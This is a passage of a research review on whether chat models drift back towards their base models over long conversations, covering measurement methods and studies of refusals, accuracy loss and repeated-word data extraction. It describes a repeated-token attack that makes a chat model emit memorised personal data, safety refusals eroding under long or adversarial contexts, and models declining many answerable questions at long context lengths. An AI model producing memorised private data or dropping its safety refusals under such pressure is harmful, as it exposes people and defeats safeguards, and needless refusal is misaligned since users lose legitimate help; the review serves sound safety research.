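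A more informative measure from the same study divides the variance between the models' average end points by the spread of a single model's final messages. It ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus to 4.10 for Gemini Flash. It was below 1 for five of the eight models, so their final messages varied more from topic to topic than the models' averages differed from each other. The regions where the models end up seem to be real but broad.

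This result fits convergence on post-training habits, but it doesn't count against reversion. The models didn't share a base model, so each could have been returning to its own, and different bases could have led them to different regions. Distances between messages also measure only what the models wrote, and two models with quite different output probabilities can write similar messages.

The 2026 forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes a small experiment that comes closest to a sibling test. It was meant to test the theory that models in long conversations with themselves return to "base model mode". Copies of Olmo models from several stages of post-training talked to each other for 30 turns, with five different opening prompts.

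Conversations ended differently depending on the model's training stage. In the line of models for ordinary conversation, the version after supervised fine-tuning got stuck repeating empty courtesies, such as offers to assist. After preference training, the same line produced programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot kept advancing. Late in the reasoning line's reinforcement learning, four of five conversations turned into short meditative messages with plant emoji. If every stage had been returning to one base, the endings should have been more alike. The finished models from the two lines both covered varied topics and sometimes fell into loops of farewells, but several unrelated models also ended with long goodbyes.

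In the comments on the post, the author still leaned towards the view that the models were returning to their base models, because the versions from early in fine-tuning repeated themselves so much. A reader then measured how far a compression program could shrink each set of conversations, which is a rough guide to repetition. For OLMo 2 32B, the conversations shrank about 20-fold after supervised fine-tuning, 17-fold after preference training and 15-fold in the final version, so versions with less post-training were more repetitive in this family. But repetition need not mean a return to the base model, since a phrase like "I'm here to assist" comes from assistant training, and a model can repeat itself simply because its output has broken down.

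The experiment can't show which of these readings is right, because it had five conversations per model and no base model for comparison. A better test could use the three lines of Olmo 3 7B, give each its own long conversations, and score a shared set of replies with all three at several conversation lengths. Including the base model and a few unrelated chat models would show whether the three Olmo models were becoming more alike and whether their shared base was the reason.

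## Telling reversion from a general loss of quality

Suppose a user asks about train times late in a conversation. One chat model replies with three fluent paragraphs of a travel blog, and another with "the the platform of of". Both have failed, but probably for different reasons. The fitted weight λ might not distinguish these failures, because it describes how a model's probabilities have changed, not whether the text makes sense.

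Late replies therefore need two scores, one for likeness to the base model and one for quality as text. Quality here means how well the reply reads, whether or not it answers the question. The travel blog ignores the user but would be a good continuation of a web page, which suggests reversion. Neither model would normally write the broken sentence, so it suggests degradation.

| | Reads well as text | Reads badly as text |
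|---|---|---|
| **Closer to the base model than early replies were** | Reversion | A base model that itself fails at this length, or a breakdown that produces base-like text |
| **No closer to the base model** | No drift, adaptation, or convergence on post-training habits | Generic degradation |

### Scoring likeness to the base model

The simplest score is the average log probability per token that the base model gives to a late reply. An experimenter can compare it with the score from the chat model after a short context. The invented figures below, in nats per token, show how this comparison can mislead.

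| Text | Base model | Chat model, short context | Base minus chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical continuation by the base model | −1.4 | −2.6 | +1.2 |
| Typical early reply by the chat model | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| One phrase repeated many times | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Broken text | −7.0 | −9.0 | +2.0 |

The broken text is the most base-like of the four by the last column, although the base model would almost never write it. A chat model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, so it may give an unexpected token an even lower probability than the base model does. The base model's score alone is no better, because it is highest for the repeated phrase, where each repetition makes the next one easier to predict.

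A better standard is the score the base model gives its own samples, here −1.4. A late reply should count as base-like only if its score is close to −1.4 *and* the base model assigns it a higher probability than the chat model does. This rules out the repeated phrase, which is too predictable, and the broken text, which is too improbable.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) showed in *MAUVE* that a single likelihood score can be badly misleading. They compared the perplexity of text from GPT-2, an early base model, with that of human writing. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token.) Greedy decoding, which tends to produce loops, came closer to the human perplexity than ordinary sampling did, with a gap of 11.3 against 19.3. They could also match the human perplexity almost exactly with deliberately bad text, by starting with random tokens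 and choosing the rest to bring the average into line.

Their alternative, also called **MAUVE**, compares two collections of text. A language model first converts each text into a list of numbers representing its content. A clustering program sorts the texts into about 500 groups, and the share of texts in each group gives one histogram for each collection, *P* and *Q*. The two histograms are then mixed in varying proportions,

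*R* = *wP* + (1 − *w*)*Q*,

with *w* between 0 and 1. Each mixture gives one point on a curve:

( e^(−*c* KL(*Q*‖*R*)), e^(−*c* KL(*P*‖*R*)) ).

The constant *c*, usually 5, only sets the scale. MAUVE is the area under the curve, which is 1 if the histograms are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap. The first coordinate falls when *Q* contains texts that are rare in *P*, and the second falls when *Q* lacks texts that are common in *P*. Comparing each histogram with a mixture keeps the divergences finite even if some groups contain texts from only one collection.

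Pillutla and colleagues compared machine text with human text. To test for reversion, an experimenter would replace the human text with samples from the paired base model and check whether late replies score higher against them than early replies do. If a fifth of the late replies have left the groups that contain ordinary assistant answers, the histograms also show whether those replies joined groups full of base samples or formed new ones.

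The method needs many samples. Pillutla and colleagues generated 5,000 texts for each setting, far more than a token-by-token comparison requires. As with the divergence measurements, the experimenter should collect samples from the base model both after the real transcript and after a neutral document.

### Judging quality

Human raters are the obvious judges of quality, provided they don't know which model wrote each text. In the study by Pillutla and colleagues, each rater saw the opening of a text with two continuations and rated which was more natural on a five-point scale. The researchers compared 36 pairs of sources, with human writing as one of the sources, and collected 90 ratings for each pair. They kept the continuations to 256 tokens because people find longer texts hard to judge. They used the ratings to fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a score. The difference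 between two scores is the log odds that raters prefer one source to the other, so a difference of 1 means they prefer the higher-scoring source about 73% of the time.

A study of drift could use the same procedure with four sources: early replies, late replies, base samples and replies from a deliberately damaged chat model. Raters should judge separately whether a reply makes sense as a continuation of the preceding page and whether it does what the user asked. If they gave a single overall score, they would probably mark down the travel blog for ignoring the question, and reversion would look like a general loss of quality.

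A program can check for repetition by counting how many four-token sequences in a reply are distinct. In the web-text experiment, this count had a correlation of 0.74 with ratings of how human the text seemed, compared with 0.95 for MAUVE. A second measure of repetition had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.17). Repetition counts are good for catching loops but can't replace raters. They also can't show whether a loop comes from reversion or a general loss of quality, since a base model can get stuck in loops too.

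The base model must go through the same tests as the chat model at every context length. Pillutla and colleagues found that GPT-2's text became less like human writing as it grew towards 1,024 tokens, and they cite earlier observations that such models wander off topic and become incoherent. GPT-2 is old, and the study varied the length of its output, not of a conversation. But a current base model may also write badly after 50,000 tokens. If it does, a chat model that had fully reverted would write badly too, and an experimenter who expected fluent web text would mistake the reversion for a general loss of quality.

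### Damaging a chat model on purpose

If a reply late in a conversation is both worse and more like the base model's, the loss of quality alone may explain the resemblance. To check this, the experimenter can damage the chat model, test it in a short conversation before any drift, and measure how far the damage alone moves its replies towards the base model's.

An experimenter can damage a chat model's replies by raising the sampling temperature, adding random noise to the model's parameters, or quantising the model, which stores each parameter with less precision. The experimenter would apply each method at several strengths and have raters judge the results alongside replies from late in long conversations. The experimenter would then compare the late replies with the damaged replies that raters found equally bad.

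Suppose the MAUVE score against base samples is 0.30 for early replies and 0.50 for late ones. If replies from a damaged model that are as bad as the late ones score 0.33, loss of quality accounts for little of the rise, and reversion becomes more likely. If they score 0.48, loss of quality accounts for nearly all of it. The experimenter can also check whether the late replies are closer to the damaged model's replies than to the base samples.

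The same nominal amount of damage can affect two models very differently. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) tested several Llama models on science and mathematics exam questions. The tests raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and allowed every token, instead of only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The accuracy of the Llama 3 70B base model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of its chat version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Experimenters should therefore set the strength of the damage by its effect on quality.

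None of the three methods is completely neutral. A higher temperature flattens the chat model's distribution, which alone can bring it closer to an uncertain base model. Coarse quantisation may undo some of the post-training. For example, if post-training changed a parameter from 0.412 to 0.418, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.4 for both models. The control would then contain the effect it is supposed to exclude. To check for this, the experimenter can quantise the base model in the same way and count how many parameters that differed before are now equal. Random noise doesn't undo post-training in this way, so it is probably the best of the three controls.

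### Worse answers in fluent text

The best-known measurements of models getting worse over a conversation are of accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models usually handle well and split each instruction across several messages. In one school mathematics problem, a boy is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. The user first asks how long it will be before he is ready, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

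Another model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Performance averaged 39% lower than when the model received the original instruction all at once. Giving the model all the pieces together as a list caused only a small loss, so splitting the instruction had not removed much information.

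The models' best attempts got only slightly worse. The main change was that the gap between good and bad runs of the same conversation more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details, or proposed a full solution too early and then kept relying on it. They also wrote overly long answers.

Newer models do a little better. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team repeated the test on more recent models and found an average loss of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

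A chat model's answers can get worse while the text stays fluent. For example, it may propose a solution too early and explain it at too much length, which is more typical of an eager assistant than of a base model. Experimenters therefore need to report accuracy separately from text quality. Someone who saw only that accuracy had fallen towards the base model's level could wrongly conclude that the chat model had reverted.

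Length is also an unlikely cause. Most of these conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, and the loss appeared with only two turns. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, found a similarly early drop. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, then stayed around 60. If the effect of post-training wore off gradually with length, the score should have kept falling.

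The model's own earlier replies seem to cause some of the damage. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same split instructions with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Splitting the instruction lowered the models' scores by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

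The edit also made the history shorter, so in 264 conversations they repeated the neutral word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 from the short replacement in the same conversations. The content of the model's replies therefore mattered more than their length. However, they matched length in words rather than tokens, and the effect varied widely between tasks. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling functions but fell by 0.133 on programming, where earlier drafts are presumably useful.

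The models also seem to keep their underlying ability in long conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misjudge what the user wants rather than becoming less capable. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to answer instructions split across several turns as they would have answered the complete instructions. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance without a stronger model to learn from. None of these studies measured movement towards the base model, so they can't rule out some, but bad guesses that the model then builds on are enough to explain most of the loss.

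### The branching factor

A model's **branching factor**, as Yang, Li and Holtzman call it, can help to distinguish reversion from confusion. It is the exponential of the model's average entropy per token, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy.

In the earlier example of a reply that opens with "Sure", "Well" or "I", the chat model's probabilities (0.80, 0.15 and 0.05) have an entropy of 0.61 nats, so its branching factor is e^0.61, or about 1.8. The base model's probabilities (0.20, 0.30 and 0.50) have an entropy of 1.03 nats, which gives a branching factor of 2.8, out of a maximum of 3 for three tokens.

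In the models that Yang and colleagues tested, post-training usually made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller. The difference was greatest at the start of a reply, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. A reverting chat model should therefore become less certain, especially in the first few words of each reply.

However, the branching factor also tends to fall as a model writes, in base models and chat models alike, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When researchers replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. The narrowing therefore seems to come from the model reading its own output, and something unexpected can reverse it for a while. In a small test of models acting as agents, news that disrupted part of the plan also raised the branching factor,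 though less in models with heavier post-training.

A fall in the branching factor during a conversation is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual. It could be ordinary narrowing or convergence on a few stock phrases, and a value very close to 1 suggests a loop. A rise might be reversion, but the user may also have said something surprising, or the model may be confused. Because every user message brings new information, the branching factor may rise at the start of each reply and fall again by the end, which is another reason to compare early and late replies at the same positions.

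The base model's branching factor at the same point sets a rough upper limit on what reversion can explain. A chat model that had completely reverted would match it. One that only sometimes behaved like its base could have a higher branching factor than either original model, but at any single token it could be at most twice the larger of theirs. If a chat model reaches 7 where both the base model and the original chat model are below 3, reversion can't explain all of the rise. A rise that stays below the limit could come from reversion or from a general loss of quality, so the experimenter has to check whether the model has also acquired the base model's preferences.

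A partial reversion might barely change the branching factor. In one set of checkpoints that Yang and colleagues measured on story writing, the branching factor was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.17 after preference training. A long conversation that undid only the preference training would raise it by less than a tenth. The branching factor is also an average, so two models with the same value can spread their probability quite differently over the course of a reply.

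### The repeated-word case

The most striking evidence for reversion may instead be evidence of a breakdown. In the 2023 experiment by Nasr and colleagues, ChatGPT repeated a single word several hundred times and then stopped responding like a chat assistant. Most of what followed was nonsense, but a small part was text memorised from pretraining, including passages from novels and people's contact details. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that covers the same work, reports that ChatGPT stopped responding like an assistant almost every time.

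The experiment showed that pretraining data survives post-training. The researchers later gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 memorised passages in the ordinary way, and it completed only 3.5% of them, while a related OpenAI model without the conversational format completed 75%. Post-training had evidently made the passages harder to extract.

Google has since tested newer models in 3,750 trials with 125 different repeated characters, described in its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The Gemini 2.5 models left the task in about 59% of trials, compared with 69% for two Gemini 2.0 models. Only about 0.2% of the resulting text was memorised, and much of that was standard code or web content. Base models also copy only a small share of what they write, so the low figure is not evidence against reversion. Interpreting it would require the rate for Gemini's own base model in the same trials, which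 the report does not give.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the behaviour to a fault in attention. Researchers call the first token of a text an **attention sink**, because it draws much of a model's attention whatever the token is. This appears to help models write fluently. In the models Yona and colleagues studied, the first attention layer marks the first token. One or two neurons in a later layer respond to the mark by making that token's internal values extremely large, which draws attention to it in the layers that follow.

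The first layer can recognise the opening token because that token has nothing earlier to attend to. Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each token so far, so for the first token the output is just that token's own vector, *v*. But if every token is the same word, all the vectors are *v*, and their average is *v* whatever the weights are. The layer therefore can't distinguish the thousandth repetition from the start of a text.

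Instructions before the repeated word change the average slightly, but their influence shrinks as the repetitions accumulate. If attention were spread evenly, 20 tokens of instructions would have 2% of the weight after 1,000 repetitions. Yona and colleagues proved that the difference disappears as the number of repetitions grows. In practice the fault appeared after about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in Llama 2 and 4,000 in a Llama 3 chat model. The model then treats the repeated words as attention sinks, which disrupts its normal processing.

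Two later studies support this account. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that every position behaves like a sink when Qwen3-4B or BLOOM reads repeated tokens. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) fed five models sequences of 64 identical tokens, some with one different token near the start. In Llama 3.2 3B, the extreme values appeared at every position when the sequence was uniform, but when it contained a different token, they subsided after that token. The effect was consistent in three models, and weaker and less predictable in a Mistral model and a small Pythia model.

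The fault doesn't depend on post-training, since Yona and colleagues also found it in the base models LLaMA-1 and Pythia-12b. After 50 repetitions of one short word, Pythia-12b produced a fluent explanation of 3D printing that closely resembled a page in its training data. This can't have been reversion, because Pythia-12b had no assistant behaviour to lose. A chat model with the same fault may also produce such text without reverting.

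The researchers could remove the fault by holding one neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. In LLaMA-1, this stopped the unrelated text in the examples they published. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two points in each of the three models they tested. They could not explain why the fault makes a model produce memorised text. Perhaps the model mistakes its position for the start of a new document and begins writing one.

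Base-like text can therefore result from a breakdown. It would still count as reversion if the chat model's probabilities had moved towards the base model's, but the cause would be a specific fault that developers might be able to repair without further training. An experimenter with an open model pair could test this directly by giving the chat model and its base the same repeated word, with and without the repair, and scoring all four outputs on both scales. If the repair stopped the chat model from leaving the dialogue, its post-training must have been intact all along.

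This particular fault is unlikely to explain drift in ordinary conversations, which don't contain hundreds of identical words in a row.

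## Reading style and refusals for signs of the base model

The tests that compare probabilities don't work on most commercial chat models, but anyone can collect what such a model writes. If the model reverts during a conversation, its later replies should read more like a base model's text, and the way it handles requests it would normally refuse should become more like a base model's. Without the paired base model, an experimenter can show only that a closed model has come to resemble base models in general. It therefore makes sense to develop the style and refusal tests on open pairs, where their results can be checked against the measured divergence.

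### Signs in the text

| Sign | Why it suggests the base model | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The reply goes on to write the user's next message | A base model continues the whole transcript, whoever is speaking | A request for a dialogue; a fault in the chat template |
| The reply doesn't end | A chat model learns in post-training when to stop | A loop; a habit of long answers |
| Offers of further help and similar phrases disappear | They are rarer on web pages than in assistants' replies | An informal user, or one who complained about them |
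| Headings, bullet points and bold type disappear | Base models mostly write plain text | A conversation that has become personal |
| Bylines, metadata or reader comments appear | They surround much of the text on the web | A web page that the user pasted in |

On a closed model, the developer's software can hide the first sign. It normally stops the output at the marker that ends the model's turn, so nobody sees any user message the model would have written after it.

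Arbitrary choices are another sign, and they are easier to measure. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their chat versions on choosing one of 30 whole numbers. In all 15 pairs, the chat model spread its probability less evenly across the numbers. The base version of OLMo 2 7B gave its most likely number a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for an even spread. In another pair, the base model's most likely number was 17, at 17.8%, while the chat model chose 15 with a probability of 99.3%.

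A chat model that reverted should spread its choices more widely. To test this on a closed model, an experimenter could ask for a number in many separate copies of the same conversation. The paper's measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. This measure needs many samples because, with only 200, a model that chose evenly would appear to be about 0.15 away from an even spread by chance, while the true distance for the OLMo 2 base model is only 0.063. With 2,000 samples, the chance figure falls to about 0.05. A wider spread could also mean that the distribution has only flattened, so the experimenter would also need to check whether the model has come to favour the same numbers as the base model.

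### Building a classifier

A classifier can combine many weak signs into one score. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to identify which language model wrote a text. After training on 10,000 texts from each model, the classifier told the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B apart with 96.8% accuracy.

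That figure probably overstates how well the method would detect reversion. The researchers prompted base models with web pages and chat models with requests from a set of dialogues, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell articles from answers. It also relies on vocabulary. When the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, accuracy in telling four chat models apart fell only from 96.3% to 88.9%. This is a problem because vocabulary also changes when a conversation moves from recipes to a divorce, even without any reversion.

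The training texts should therefore match in subject. The experimenter can put the same questions to both models in the same short conversations, and stop the base model when it begins the user's next message. Some base samples should also continue the openings of web pages. A base model given a question in a transcript tends to imitate an assistant, but a chat model that reverts might start writing a document, so the classifier should recognise both kinds of text.

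The simplest way to match length is to cut every text to the same number of tokens. About 256 is enough, because Sun and colleagues found little improvement beyond that. Cutting removes the endings, so the experimenter must record separately whether each reply stopped. Studies that need whole texts can instead compare texts whose size is common in both the base and chat versions. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) did this to check its comparison of how often eight base models and their chat versions repeated earlier grammatical structures, using texts whose size fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles for both versions.

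The classifier must also be trained on broken text from a deliberately damaged chat model. Otherwise it has to label such text as base or chat when it is neither. When Sun and colleagues left the chat model Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT.

### Testing the classifier before using it

The experimenter should first test the classifier on new subjects. In the study by Sun and colleagues, a classifier trained on one set of dialogues scored 96.3% on new texts from the same set, but 89.9% on replies to real users' messages from another collection.

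A new pair of models is a harder test for a classifier. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three models of different sizes, all trained from scratch on the same data. A classifier identified which model wrote a text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even different random starting values for the parameters could make models distinguishable. A classifier trained on a single pair may therefore learn the quirks of those two models. If one trained on the Olmo and Apertus pairs also separates a Gemma pair, it has probably learned something about base models in general, and this check is essential for closed models.

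The test texts should also be replies in a conversation, like the texts the classifier will later judge. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested existing detectors of machine-written text on output from a chat version of Olmo 3.1 32B. The detectors did much worse when the model was following an instruction than when it was continuing a passage.

The classifier should also be tested on artificial cases. It should respond to text from a blend of the chat model and its base, but not to text from the chat model at a higher temperature. Sun and colleagues report an encouraging result on temperature. A classifier they trained to distinguish greedy decoding from ordinary sampling in one Llama chat model was right only 59.6% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

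Even a good classifier will label some ordinary chat replies as base text. Let *f* be the share of ordinary chat replies that it labels this way, *h* the share of real base text, and *m* the share of late replies. The true share of base-like late replies is then about

(*m* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*).

If *f* is 3%, *h* is 97% and *m* is 12%, the estimate is just under 10%. But if the classifier mislabels 10% of ordinary replies on the subject of the late turns, the estimate falls to about 2%. The experimenter should therefore measure *f* in short conversations on the same subjects as the late turns. The formula assumes each reply is either entirely base-like or entirely ordinary, so it suits occasional lapses into base-like text better than a slight change in every reply.

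### What commercial detectors respond to

Commercial AI-text detectors respond strongly to post-training, although they were designed to tell AI text from human text. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had base and chat models continue the first sentences of 256 human-written and 256 AI-written passages. They then used two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, to score only the text the models added. After human-written openings, the Llama 3 8B base model's text received an average human score of 96.7% from GPTZero and 98.8% from Pangram, while the chat version's text received 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen3 8B and after AI-written openings.

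A chat model's human score should therefore rise if the model reverts. It may also rise because the model adapts to the user's writing. Xu and colleagues found that the models' text looked slightly more human after a human-written opening than after an AI-written one. That opening was only one sentence, while a long conversation may contain thousands of words from the user. To check for adaptation, the experimenter can run conversations of the same length in which another model writes the user's messages. If the score rises only when a person writes them, adaptation is the better explanation.

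The detectors also measure resemblance to human writing, which is not quite the same as resemblance to a base model. The experiment used continuations of documents rather than replies. Because the detectors' makers update them, the experimenter should score the early and late replies at the same time.

### Counting features of style

Studies that count particular features of style give less clear results. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compared 16 models with human writers in English and Czech, using a method from linguistics that groups many features into a few dimensions, such as how narrative a text is. According to a summary in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), base models were generally closer to human style than chat models were. But each model differed from human style in its own way, and the differences also varied by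 genre. A change of genre during a conversation could therefore look like a change in the model.

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) compared four pairs of base and chat models and found no significant difference in how often they used 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", relative to human writing. Mahapatra counted the features in 1,000 texts from each model and divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in human writing. The average ratio was higher for the chat model in three of the four pairs, but the p-values ranged from 0.26 to 0.89. Mahapatra concludes that post-training does not make the distinctive style of AI text worse.

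The data are too noisy to support that conclusion. In the OLMo 1B pair, the average ratio rose from about 8 in the base model to 105 in the chat model. Headings account for more than four fifths of the chat model's ratio. When a ratio depends so heavily on one feature, even a very large change can fail to reach significance.

The study is better evidence that base models can have the mannerisms people associate with chat models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human texts did. Mahapatra attributes this to the prompts, which called for formal exposition, a style that makes up only part of the pretraining data. The base model's average ratio was even slightly higher than its chat version's, so an experimenter who took fewer mannerisms as a sign of reversion could get the direction wrong. The same caution applies to the text features in *ContextEcho*.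 An experimenter should choose features by counting them in samples from the base and chat models under test.

### Base models refuse too

A fall in refusals over a long conversation does not by itself show that a chat model has moved back towards its base model, because some base models also refuse harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted replies that began with phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat versions 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. These results contradict the usual assumption, stated in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

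Two of the three base models came out after ChatGPT and could have learned from its refusals on the web. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained almost entirely on older text but still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version were long and moralising. Older base models also gave what the researchers call incompetent refusals, replying that they did not understand or could not help. The wording of refusals late in a conversation can therefore be as informative as their number.

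A base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt. The comments on the post describe a later check in which the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only labels for the user and the assistant. When the prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, often incompetently. The experimenter therefore has to measure the base model's refusals after the same transcript as well as in a neutral context.

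Chat models also start from very different refusal rates. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. A chat model like this might refuse *more* if it moved back towards its base model.

The overall refusal rate is therefore less useful than the pattern across kinds of request. The table gives invented rates for a chat model early in a conversation, its base model, and two possible results late in the conversation.

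| Kind of request | Chat model, early | Base model | Late result A | Late result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 96% | 60% | 78% | 92% |
| Fraud | 90% | 20% | 55% | 88% |
| Insults | 80% | 50% | 65% | 18% |
| Harmless | 2% | 4% | 3% | 2% |

In both late results, the model refuses an average of 66% of the harmful requests, down from 89%. In result A, its refusal rate for every kind of request has moved halfway to the base model's, as we would expect from partial reversion. In result B, nearly all of the drop is in requests for insults, which the model now refuses much less often than its base does. Reversion can't explain a refusal rate below the base model's, but adaptation to the conversation could, if the user had already talked the model into writing a few insults. Conversation content may also explain why chat models in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*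 (2026) complied much more often after an adversarial user kept pressing them.

Refusals can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models descriptions of a fictional world and asked questions that contained a false statement, which the model was supposed to correct. With 2,000 tokens of description, Claude Haiku 4.5 always gave an answer. With 128,000 tokens, it declined to answer 89.6% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 15.4% at 2,000 tokens to 78.8% at 512,000. Someone who counted refusals without reading the requests might conclude that these models had become more cautious.

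Eliav also asked 20 fixed questions at every length, because the main questions changed with the text. One model's recall seemed to improve from 90% to 100% as the text doubled in length, but it did not improve on the fixed questions. A test of refusals needs to use the same requests at every length for the same reason.

### Refusals that move in opposite directions

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured both refusals and ability as the context grew. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks with simulated tools, such as a search engine. It has harmful tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation, and harmless tasks for comparison. The researchers chose the easiest version, which gives detailed instructions and names the first tool to use, so that failures would be more likely to come from the length of the context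 than from poor planning.

They padded the task with up to 200,000 tokens, placed before or after it. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on related subjects, or descriptions of other tasks. The table shows the main results, which are for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
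| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to about 10% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the context limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The 10% figure for Grok comes from the paper's abstract. According to the results section, its refusal rate only halved, which would leave it at about 40%. Either way, fewer refusals did not mean that Grok was carrying out more harmful tasks, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless ones.

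Generic degradation explains these results best. A model that can no longer follow its task may fail to detect that the task is harmful, or may decline a task it can no longer interpret, so refusals could rise or fall as ability declines. The effect of the padding's position supports this explanation. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task, although the context was just as long, so distance from the instructions mattered as well as total length. With more padding, a larger share of Grok's refusals also came only after it had started using tools, possibly because it took longer to detect the harm.

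Reversion could also move refusals in opposite directions if each model was approaching its own base's rate. The figures conflict on how far Grok's rate fell. If it fell to 40%, both models ended up at about the same level, not far from the 48% that Kissane and colleagues found for base models on other requests. If it fell to 10%, the two models passed each other, and reversion would require Grok's base to refuse much less than GPT-4.1-nano's, although Grok started out refusing far more. Nobody outside the companies can check this. But a steady return to the base would not explain why GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose and then fell again when the padding reached 800,000 tokens, while its performance kept getting worse.

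The other two explanations account for less of this. Random tokens contain no examples of refusing or complying for a model to adapt to. Convergence requires many of the model's own replies in the context, and here its only replies were the steps it had taken in the current task. Grok also moved away from its habit of refusing.

Some of the refusals may have come from safety filters rather than the models, because the researchers accessed the models through commercial services, which can apply their own filters. Running the same tasks on an open base model and its chat version would remove this doubt and also provide the base model's refusal rate for each category.

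### When old behaviour comes back

A chat model could refuse exactly as often as its base on every kind of request and still have a different output distribution. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) studied a similar question in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They took small base models, lightly trained them to follow instructions, and then fine-tuned them for up to 1,024 steps on a new behaviour, such as answering harmful requests safely or writing positive film reviews.

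Next, they trained each model in the opposite direction until its behaviour returned to the starting level. In the safety case, the share of safe answers had to be within half a percentage point of the original. They then measured the average log probability per token that the model gave to the texts from the first round of training. If the old distribution had come back with the old behaviour, this figure should have returned to its original value.

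Reversing the safety training did not fully restore the original model. In one run with Gemma 2 2B, the average log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.376 nats before any safety training and −1.041 after 1,024 steps of safety training and the reversal. The model was no safer than at the start, but it still gave a typical token of those answers about 40% more probability. After only 128 steps and a reversal, the average was −1.152. The researchers found a lasting difference in all three runs of every experiment, and it generally grew with the amount of initial training. Models with more initial training also relearned the behaviour faster.

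Part of the difference may come from the reversal itself. Training on negative film reviews, for example, probably also makes positive ones easier to predict, because both are film reviews. The evidence is narrow, since the published log probabilities are for one model with 2 billion parameters, and the study covered only supervised fine-tuning.

The more basic limit is that the study concerns changes to a model's weights, which don't change during a conversation. The results therefore can't show how much of the assistant's distribution remains late in a conversation. But an experimenter can use the same method on a chat model and its base model if both have open weights. Once the conversation is long enough that the chat model's refusals match the base model's, the experimenter would use both models to score a fixed set of the chat model's early replies. If the chat model still gives those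 replies a much higher probability than the base model does, it has come to refuse like its base without returning to the base's distribution.

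## Comparing internal activations

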